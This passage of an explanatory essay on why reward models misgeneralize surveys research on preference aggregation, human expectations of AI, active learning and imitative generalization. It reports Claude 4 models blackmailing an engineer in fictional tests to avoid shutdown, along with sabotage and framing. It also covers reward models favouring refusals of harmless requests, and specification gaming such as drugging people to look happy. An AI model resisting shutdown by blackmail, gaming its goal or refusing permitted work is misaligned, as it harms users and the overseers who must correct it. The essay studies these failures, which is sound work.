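$$r(\text{cheap}) > r(\text{large}) > r(\text{central}) > r(\text{cheap})$$

which is impossible. A reward model with one score per apartment therefore has to contradict at least one of her choices, and she may well object when it does. But if she would pay a little for each swap she prefers, she could go around the circle and end up with the same apartment and less money. Rodemann and colleagues cite many studies in which people choose in circles like this while agreeing that they shouldn't. Once the woman sees her three choices side by side, she may accept the model's ranking.

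The pneumonia model showed no clear increase in risk after age 85, though most people would expect pneumonia to be more dangerous at 98 than at 88. Caruana and colleagues offer three possible reasons: treatment may work equally well at those ages, other illnesses may be more likely to cause death, or the model may have missed a real increase. Nobody can say the verdict is wrong without knowing which explanation is true.

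The tests can mislead. People from every group may share the same mistake, and Ilievski and colleagues note that humans overgeneralize too, for example by stereotyping. People can also easily invent a missing fact to explain a verdict. The risk predicted by the pneumonia model rises slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care early, but other explanations are also plausible.

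It is better to find a fact that someone can check. The model's graph for heart rate also looked strange, because it was flat from 40 to 120. The researchers checked the records and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently, all of those rates counted as normal and were recorded as zero.

### When people disagree with each other

The first test is hard to apply because a majority can hide a group that sees things differently. Suppose 90 of 100 judges call a verdict absurd. The other ten may have misread the question if they have nothing in common, but if they are the only ten judges from a particular country, the verdict isn't obviously wrong to people there. A developer therefore needs to report agreement separately for each group, with enough judges in each to measure it.

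Standard reward models remove this information. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of 60% of raters who prefer direct answers and 40% who prefer careful caveats. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favor of direct answers. The gap would be the same if every rater were torn and chose the direct answer 60% of the time. In both cases, a chatbot trained hard enough on these scores will give direct answers to everyone.

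The problem grows as people differ on more matters of style. If they split 60 to 40 on each of ten unrelated ones, only about 0.6% side with the majority every time. Gârbacea argues that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist.

She also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method can combine several people's rankings into one while meeting a few modest conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly, because reward models average scores instead of combining rankings. Her point is that any way of combining preferences favors somebody.

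Whether an error looks obvious can depend on culture. Gârbacea reports that language models usually describe Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. Western raters might find nothing wrong with that answer, while people elsewhere could spot the error at once.

Two people can disagree about whether an assistant should use first names without either being wrong, but if they disagree about whether it may harm someone, at least one of them seems to be wrong. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of view a shallow preference and the second a deep value. When people sorted examples into these categories, about 70% of their answers matched the intended one, excluding answers at the midpoint of the scale. For the preferences kept in the final test, the figure was about 90%.

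They then tested whether nine language models follow the value or the style when a user's past choices fit both. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always preferred, say, a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. It then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. The models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time. Telling them to follow the value raised the rate, but it stayed below 50%.

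This result shows how the models choose between two rules that fit the user's choices equally well. It doesn't show that 70% of their predictions were obvious errors, because some people do care more about style than about an abstract difference between two good principles. Before calling the predictions errors, a developer would have to show the same choices to people and find that those people consistently predict the user will choose by value rather than style.

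### The case against fitting human judgment

Rodemann and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't fit models to observed human behavior, including preference data, before release unless they have to. Their main reason is that such data contain biases that don't shrink as the data set grows. The people who agree to rate answers differ from those who refuse. Raters tend to agree with statements and to favor whichever option comes first or last. Earlier chatbot answers may also have changed what raters expect, so a new model can learn tastes that older models helped to create.

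They also worry that imitating people limits what a system can discover. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games, was weaker than its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them.

Their alternative is to write down principles first and train the model to follow them, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at acting on them. One example is a method that skips any question whose answer follows from a person's earlier answers. If the woman picks the cheap apartment over the large one and the large one over the central one, the method infers that she prefers the cheap one to the central one. This guarantees a consistent ranking, but the ranking can depend on the order of the questions. If the first two questions instead compare the central apartment with each of the others, she picks the large one over the central one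 and the central one over the cheap one, so the method ranks the large one first.

Rodemann and colleagues present a counterargument to their own position: fitting models to human preferences often works. It has made small language models more useful than larger ones, and it lets a developer tailor a model to a particular group and task.

Another objection is that principles can't replace human judgment. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who wins, but no such rules determine which answer about yogurt is better. Requiring consistency isn't enough either, because a model that ranks puppets above people and people above chairs is consistent. To reject that ranking, someone has to judge that people matter more than puppets, which is the kind of judgment the principles were supposed to replace.

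The evidence for principles relies on human judgment too. In the experiment with two methods of choosing words, the measure based on stated principles looks better because human evaluators preferred the text it scored higher. Liu and colleagues also found that training a model on a principle can change its other values in ways the principle's wording doesn't suggest.

Rodemann and colleagues are right that quick choices are a poor standard. They want developers to state openly which choices count as mistakes, because somebody has to decide this and behavior alone can't show it. But this is a much stronger reason to give more weight to what people think after reflection than to stop consulting them.

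### How people expect a model to generalize

People call a verdict absurd when it differs from what they expected, so it helps to know how they form those expectations. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures this for questions with a correct answer. After seeing a model f answer one question x′, a person has some belief that it will answer another question x correctly. The paper's human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), represents that belief.

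In the survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs where a change was more likely.

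People's revisions were predictable enough that a small language model trained on the survey could identify which pairs would change their minds with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the real performance of eight language models. They scored each case by

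$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A higher α suits a user who needs to be more certain before relying on the model. After rescaling the average to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.57, for users who need to be 50% sure. For users who need to be 99% sure, it had the worst, 0.38.

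At that level almost all the weight is on wrong answers, so a score of 0.38 means people would be roughly 62% confident in answers GPT-4 got wrong. But the best of the eight language models scored only 0.39, so the ranking at high stakes is weak evidence. The confidence figures came from the small model's predictions of what people would say, and all eight language models are now old. The study measured people as a single group, so it can't show whether different groups expect different things.

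*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that these expectations come partly from people assuming that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 was given 414 school math problems, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard the problem was for people. But for every 10 percentage points harder a problem was for people, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 points.

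They also studied a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Most of its answers were very useful, but about 900 parents saw real answers that were useless because the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Some misunderstandings were ones a reasonable person might make, and others were bizarre. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but the bizarre ones reduced trust 75% more. Of the parents who saw the bizarre answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes.

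An absurd verdict is good evidence that a model is wrong about that case, but weak evidence about its overall quality. Reviewers who look for absurd answers will also tend to overlook a reward model's more reasonable-looking errors, even when those errors do as much harm.

He and colleagues extended this work from facts to preferences. They asked the people in their token experiment to predict what the AI would choose for a user. On average, people predicted a gift of 32 tokens, much closer to their own average of 27 than to GPT-4o's 49. Predictions were closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's in all nine decisions that people both made and predicted, which included gambles and waiting for a larger payment.

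People's predictions of what the AI would give also depended on their own tastes. For every 10 extra tokens a person gave, they expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of AI showed about the same tendency.

In a second experiment, people projected their own choices onto other humans to a similar degree. Someone who finds a verdict absurd will therefore tend to overestimate how many others agree. To find out whether a verdict is obviously wrong, a developer should ask people in each group for their own judgment instead of relying on one person's guess about what everyone would say.

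## Correcting the error

Once people agree that a model's verdict is wrong, the developer needs a remedy that fits the cause of the error. Asking people a few well-chosen questions takes the least effort. Collecting new kinds of comparisons takes more, and teaching a model the reasons behind people's choices can require returning to an earlier stage of training. Replacing the network's prior with a human one is the most ambitious idea and is still mostly theoretical. In the meantime, a cautious planner can steer a system away from unfamiliar options, but this doesn't correct the scores.

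### Asking people

Asking people a question helps when the data don't determine a weight and people already know the answer. The usual way to choose questions is active learning. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples well enough, finds a case where their predictions differ, and has a person label it. In the tank story, the learner could look for a picture of a tank in sunshine, and a single label would rule out brightness as the feature that identifies tanks.

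This works only if the learner is already considering tanks. Arbital describes what could happen otherwise, in a version of the story where the tank pictures are the sunny ones. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the learner probably finds it first. It then tries to locate the exact boundary between bright and dark by showing the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and labels each one "not a tank". The learner concludes that only very bright pictures contain tanks.

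Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every picture without a tank is below 0.4, and every picture with one is above 0.6. If each question halves the range where the boundary could be, ten questions locate it to within 0.0002. All ten answers are correct, and the learner still has no concept of a tank. A learner with the rule "refusing is good" could waste its questions in the same way, by asking how apologetic a refusal to a bomb-maker should be and never asking the yogurt question.

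Arbital suggests ways to look for another concept that fits the training data. A developer could block the concept the network has already learned, train it again, and see whether it finds a different one. Or a program could generate random examples of the learned concept and check whether they differ from the real training cases. If a network meant to recognize tanks has learned brightness, for example, random bright pictures will look nothing like the photographs of tanks, so the photographs must have something else in common. Arbital gives no results for either method.

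A search of this kind may find far too many features, most of them irrelevant. The happy people in a data set have brains, but they also breathe air, cast shadows and mostly live at low elevations. So the learner that Soares imagined could ask about wind and elevation long before it asked about brains. If there are 1,000 features to ask about and people will answer 20 questions, a learner that asks in random order has a 2% chance of asking about brains.

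Soares thought a system with a good enough model of people might be able to work out which questions matter to them. Language models now make a simple version of this possible. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a language model in *Asking Smarter Questions* to choose what a robot should ask.

In one of their examples, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and another person. Teachers can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations convey some wishes well and others badly. The software estimates which features the teacher neglected from how much each one varies across the demonstrations, a method from the same group's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). A language model reads the description of the task and estimates which features are irrelevant. The robot then starts with a different prior for each kind of feature:

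| Feature | Diagnosis | Prior for its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | Taught well | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Distance to the person | Neglected | Flat, so that the answers decide it |
| Distance to an apple on the table | Irrelevant | Close to zero |

Next, the robot shows the teacher two movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair with the largest expected gain in information about the weights w:

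$$\text{gain} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(w \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the robot assigns equal probability to a weight being positive or negative, an answer that settles the sign provides one bit of information. Comparing two options that differ only in their distance to the apple provides almost no information, because the robot already assigns a very high probability to the apple not mattering. The robot can also report to the teacher which feature's weight is uncertain.

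In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, this method averaged 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Screening out irrelevant features helped by itself, but much of the improvement came from discarding the misleading estimates for neglected features.

Merker and colleagues also tested the questions on 12 people. After ten questions per task, the new prior and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone. But in this study the researchers gave the software the correct diagnosis. In the simulations, the software sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded a good estimate. The robot then did worse until the answers made up for the loss.

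Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the simulated robot improved for a few questions and then got worse, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritize the feature the robot had named.

The method needs a starting list of candidate features, and in these experiments the language model only shortened that list. If "has a mind" is missing from it, the robot will never ask about it. A developer can also have a language model propose features, then ask people which ones matter before collecting any comparisons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests a similar first step. Most people could say in a few seconds whether it matters that a smiling figure has a mind.

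People can also respond to the rule itself. Taylor and colleagues mention research in which the learner requests counterexamples to its hypotheses, and this speeds up learning exponentially in some cases. Someone who reads "human-shaped things that look happy are valuable" may well think of puppets as a counterexample. But the person has to understand the rule, and a neural network doesn't come with a readable one.

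Even a well-designed set of questions can go out of date. Taylor and colleagues point out that most guarantees for active learning assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or new cases that resemble the old ones. Their example is an army that starts disguising its tanks after it learns about the classifier. Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores has a similar effect, because it keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to score.

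### Adding examples of what people reject

If the missing comparisons are known, the obvious remedy is to collect them, but they often involve behavior that nobody wanted to record. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that this is why reward models for robots give scores that are too high. Robot failures can break hardware or hurt someone, and researchers usually remove them from public data sets because they want robots to imitate successes.

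Tian and colleagues tested three recent reward models that score videos of robots. They compared the scores with judgments from RoboArena, a project in which people run robots at several sites and rate the results. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs as people did on picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% on using tools, where guessing would get 50%.

In another example, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards, a mistake that anyone who has read the instruction can see. Tian and colleagues think the models rely on signs of progress, which nearly always accompany success in their training data.

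They then added examples of failure to the prompt of one of the reward models, which uses GPT-5 to score videos, without changing its weights.

| Examples in the prompt | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and videos of failures | About 8% better on simple tasks, no improvement on tool use |
| Descriptions, videos and a reward for each moment of the failure | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

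These examples came from the same tasks as the test. So the experiment shows that a reward model can learn to recognize known kinds of failure, but it gives little evidence about failures nobody has recorded. Tian and colleagues suggest that the descriptions helped so little because current models are bad at connecting written criteria with what happens in a video. A reward model for text doesn't have to make that connection, so written descriptions might help it more.

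Tian and colleagues argue that even if GPT-5's training data included plenty of accidents, general pretraining doesn't include people's judgments about which robot behaviors to penalize. They also argue that measuring a reward model's uncertainty can't replace collecting failures, because a developer who has only seen successes can't tell how often the model wrongly rewards a failure. Both arguments seem right, and the first also applies to a language model that has learned that yogurt is harmless but still rewards the refusal.

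Artificial failures are easier to produce than real ones but may be the wrong kind. One of the three reward models learned from failures made by shuffling or disturbing recordings of successful attempts, and these failures don't look much like the mistakes robots make in practice. Similarly, a developer who made bad answers by scrambling good ones would not produce a polite refusal to discuss yogurt.

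*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes two ways to widen a data set. For a network that learns to recognize forks, a developer can vary features that matter, such as the number of tines, and features that don't, such as the lighting. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four. Two or six tines fall outside that range, and even people may hesitate to call the object a fork, so the developer has to decide how the network should classify it.

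Refusals should depend on how dangerous the request is, so the developer should include requests at many levels of danger, such as questions about yogurt, the safe dose of a painkiller, and explosives. The requests should also vary in topic, length and tone, because these shouldn't affect refusals.

This remedy covers only the dimensions somebody has thought of, because the new comparisons leave every other open weight as it was.

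Soares describes a case that nobody would have thought to list in advance. In 2002, two researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular electrical oscillation. In a simulation containing every feature they considered relevant, the program would have designed an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

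Soares also warned against correcting a goal one bad outcome at a time. If a system makes puppets to increase the number of happy-looking faces, the programmers can require real people. The system may then drug people to make them look happy, and if the programmers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centers of people's brains. Each correction is right, but the system is still looking for the easiest way to reach the same goal. So a developer should treat each new example as a hint about a missing dimension and vary that dimension widely, instead of adding only the case that went wrong. Training a second model to search for errors can reveal some unlisted dimensions, though people still have to judge what it finds.

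### Teaching reasons

A comparison records which answer somebody preferred but not why. If the model also learns the reason, it may generalize better to cases that the comparisons leave out. The most detailed evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's own language models rather than on reward models.

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether their training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model act by itself with tools. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. On this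 account, in the terms used for reward models, the safety data didn't determine how the model should act in this case, so its behavior came from its prior.

They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Tokens of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
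|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

To get example responses that included reasons, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to think carefully and act openly. They removed these instructions before training on the responses. The reasons appeared in the visible responses, not in hidden reasoning.

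The advice examples are the most surprising, because they look least like the test. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. But rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons.

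Training on scenarios like the test lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test but not on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an earlier version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to the test makes misbehavior harder to detect without removing much of it. A developer who adds food questions to the preference data and then tests the model on more food questions runs the same risk.

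The researchers tried choosing training examples by their scores from the preference model already used to train Claude. These examples worked even worse than the ones that only lowered the rate to 15%. The researchers believe the preference model was itself badly calibrated about how an AI should behave in these situations. So a developer correcting a reward model shouldn't rely on that model, or another trained on similar comparisons, to select the training data.

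Before the model learned to chat, Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how it expects AIs to behave, by training the base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large, well-made set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

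A model might learn to recite such documents without acting on them. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they seem to act on some of it. But their answers still differed depending on whether they were asked what they thought or what Claude thinks.

Some of the evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, in which only some kinds of training carried over to distant situations, but it suggests that the successes are hard to repeat reliably. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why the documents work and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to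 larger models.

A reward model starts from a base model too, so a developer could train that base model on documents about what people value and why before training it on comparisons. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this. The closest evidence from a reward model is the robot experiment with the colored cubes, where short reasons helped the model judge size instead of color. A program wrote those reasons, though, and human raters may give reasons that sound good but aren't why they chose.

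### Starting from more human-like similarities

Reasons and documents change a base model's prior indirectly. A developer might instead choose a base model whose prior is already closer to people's. Developers can compare base models by looking at which things each one treats as similar, since a learner tends to give similar things similar scores.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked out a simple case. Suppose a learner knows people's ratings of two actions, y₁ and y₂, and has to predict the rating of a third. Under a standard method called Gaussian process regression, the prediction is

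$$\hat y = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + s}$$

where s is how similar the two known actions are to each other and c is how similar the new one is to each of them. The same formula works for the puppets. Say people rate two scenes of happy people at 6 each, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and s is 0.5. The predicted rating of a hall full of puppets is then 8c. A learner that compares scenes as people do might set c at 0.1 and predict a rating of 0.8. One that mostly compares appearances might set c at 0.8 and predict 6.4.

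The researchers tested this idea on 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers then got similarity scores for the same pairs from a range of language models and measured how well each model's scores matched people's ratings.

For each set of scores, a simple learning program repeatedly chose among 25 of the actions and received people's moral rating of each choice as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. In both phases, the more closely the similarity scores matched people's, the higher the program's reward was and the fewer immoral actions it chose. As the theory predicted, errors in the similarity scores between old and new actions hurt performance more than errors in the scores among the old ones.

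Wynn and colleagues repeated this for ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness, and found much the same pattern. The exception was how difficult an action is, where the advantage on new actions was not significant. They suspect this is because difficulty depends on who is doing it. To check whether human-like similarities help with every task, they also tested a reward equal to the number of characters in the description, and found that human-like similarities were not the best choice for it.

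The study supports comparing base models in this way before training, and the comparison takes fairly few resources. The study is limited by its 50 actions, all related to justice, and by its raters, who were English-speaking internet users in the United States. The programs also couldn't change their similarity scores as they learned, while training a reward model usually changes the whole network.

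A single similarity score also can't show which similarities matter. Refusing to explain yogurt is similar to refusing to explain a bomb because both are refusals. It is also similar to a helpful answer about yogurt, since they share a topic. A base model could match people's overall judgments of similarity and still give too much weight to the similarity between refusals when it scores answers. This remedy therefore seems better suited to the puppets than to the refusals.

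### Imitative generalization

Christiano, who argued that a neural network's prior is the wrong one, also proposed a way to use a human prior instead. He called it learning the prior, and it later became known as imitative generalization. People judge explicit hypotheses, and neural networks only imitate those judgments. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the idea in detail. In outline, it works like this:

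1. The developer has labeled cases, D, and wants predictions for a different set of cases, D\*.
2. Someone writes a hypothesis, Z, in words. It contains background assumptions about how the cases relate to their labels.
3. People estimate how plausible Z is before they see the data.
4. People see single cases from D and predict the label on the assumption that Z is true. A network learns to imitate these predictions, which makes it possible to check Z against all of D.
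5. The developer searches for the hypothesis that does best on plausibility and fit together:

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z \Big[\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)\Big]$$

6. People use the winning hypothesis to label a random sample of D\*. A second network learns from these labels and predicts the rest.

Between the two rules about refusals, people again favor "refusing dangerous requests is good" by 99 to 1. If D contains only dangerous requests, both rules fit it equally well, so the favored rule scores higher by ln 99, or about 4.6. People who apply that rule to the yogurt question will choose the helpful answer, and the second network learns to do the same.

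Enough data can still outweigh people's expectations. Suppose D also includes three harmless questions, and raters preferred the refusal each time. If raters make mistakes 10% of the time, each of these choices favors the broader rule by ln 9, or about 2.2. Together they add up to 6.6, which is more than 4.6, so the broader rule is more probable.

In this scheme, people generalize from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. The networks only have to handle cases from the same distribution as their training data, which they usually do well. Some risks remain. A random sample can show that the second network is right on average, but it will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million cases. D\* also has to contain the unfamiliar cases, because if it has no puppets, nobody will be asked to label one.

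The largest open difficulty is what form Z should take. A few pages of text are easy to read but can't hold everything a large network learns from a large data set. Christiano considered hypotheses as long as a library, with another model supplying the passages relevant to each question. A person could then make a single prediction from a few passages. Estimating how plausible the whole library is would be much harder, because a false assumption might be on a page the person never sees.

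The method is also likely to be slower and harder than ordinary training, because it requires searching over long texts while training several networks, rather than fitting one network to D. Its predictions may be no better than a person could make by reading Z. This matters less for a reward model, because its purpose is to predict people's judgments, but it matters again when the answers are too long or technical for people to judge well.

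Some researchers who worked on the idea came to doubt that readable text would be enough. Geoffrey Irving thought that Z would probably end up as the weights of a neural network. People would then need tools to interpret those weights before they could judge them, and building such tools is a hard research problem. Beth Barnes, who has also written about the method, said on a podcast that nobody had a version in mind that "actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right. Developers can't use imitative generalization to repair a reward model today, but they can do a small version of it by hand, by writing down two rival rules and asking people which is more plausible.

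### A worked choice

In an invented example, a developer trains a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, mostly of answers to dangerous requests. On 200 harmless test questions, the model scores the refusal above the helpful answer 75% of the time. People from several countries choose the helpful answer 96% of the time and don't change their minds after hearing the case for refusing.

The developer looks for the cause before choosing a remedy. When prompted directly, the base model classifies 198 of the 200 questions as harmless, so it already has the right concept and a different base model probably wouldn't help much. Only 30 of the 50,000 comparisons pair a refusal with a helpful answer to a harmless question. In 27 of them, the rater chose the helpful answer, so the raters aren't biased toward refusals either. The most likely explanation is that the 30 examples are too few to outweigh the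 simpler rule, or that the network has memorized them as exceptions.

The developer starts by asking people questions, because this takes only an afternoon. A language model lists 40 features that might affect whether a refusal is right, and ten people mark the ones that matter. They choose the danger of the request and whether the user seems to be in distress. The developer had not thought of distress and finds that the data contain almost no examples of it.

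The next step is to write 600 new pairs on ten topics. People should prefer a helpful answer in half of the pairs and a refusal in the other half. Some of the harmless requests sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and some of the users are in distress. The two answers in each pair are about equally long and equally polite. If three people each spend a minute judging each pair, the judging takes 30 hours in total.

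The developer trains on six of the topics and keeps the other four for testing. What to do next depends on the results:

| Harmless requests, trained topics | Harmless requests, new topics | Dangerous requests | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 97% | The model learned the intended rule | Train a chatbot on its scores |
| 95% | 52% | 97% | It memorized exceptions | Add topics, then reasons |
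| 95% | 93% | 60% | It learned that refusing is bad | Add more dangerous requests |
| 35% | 30% | 97% | The new pairs had too little influence | Add more pairs or give them more weight |

If the second result persists after the developer adds more topics, giving the model reasons as well as comparisons is worth the extra work. Raters could add a sentence to each comparison, such as "the question is harmless and the refusal doesn't help". The developer could also train the base model on documents that explain when refusing protects someone and when it only gets in the way. Either way, the final test should use requests unlike any in the new training material.

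If raters had chosen the refusal in most of those 30 pairs, collecting more of the same judgments would have strengthened the error, and the developer would have needed to find out why they chose it. If the base model had classified the yogurt question as dangerous, the developer should have tried a better base model first.

Even after getting the best result in the table, the developer should train a chatbot on the corrected scores and read a batch of its highest-scoring answers. The chatbot might answer the yogurt question well but add a paragraph of sympathy for the user's distress. The developer would then need to separate two new rules, "comfort people who are upset" and "comfort everyone", and could begin by counting how many of the 600 pairs include a choice on which the two rules differ.
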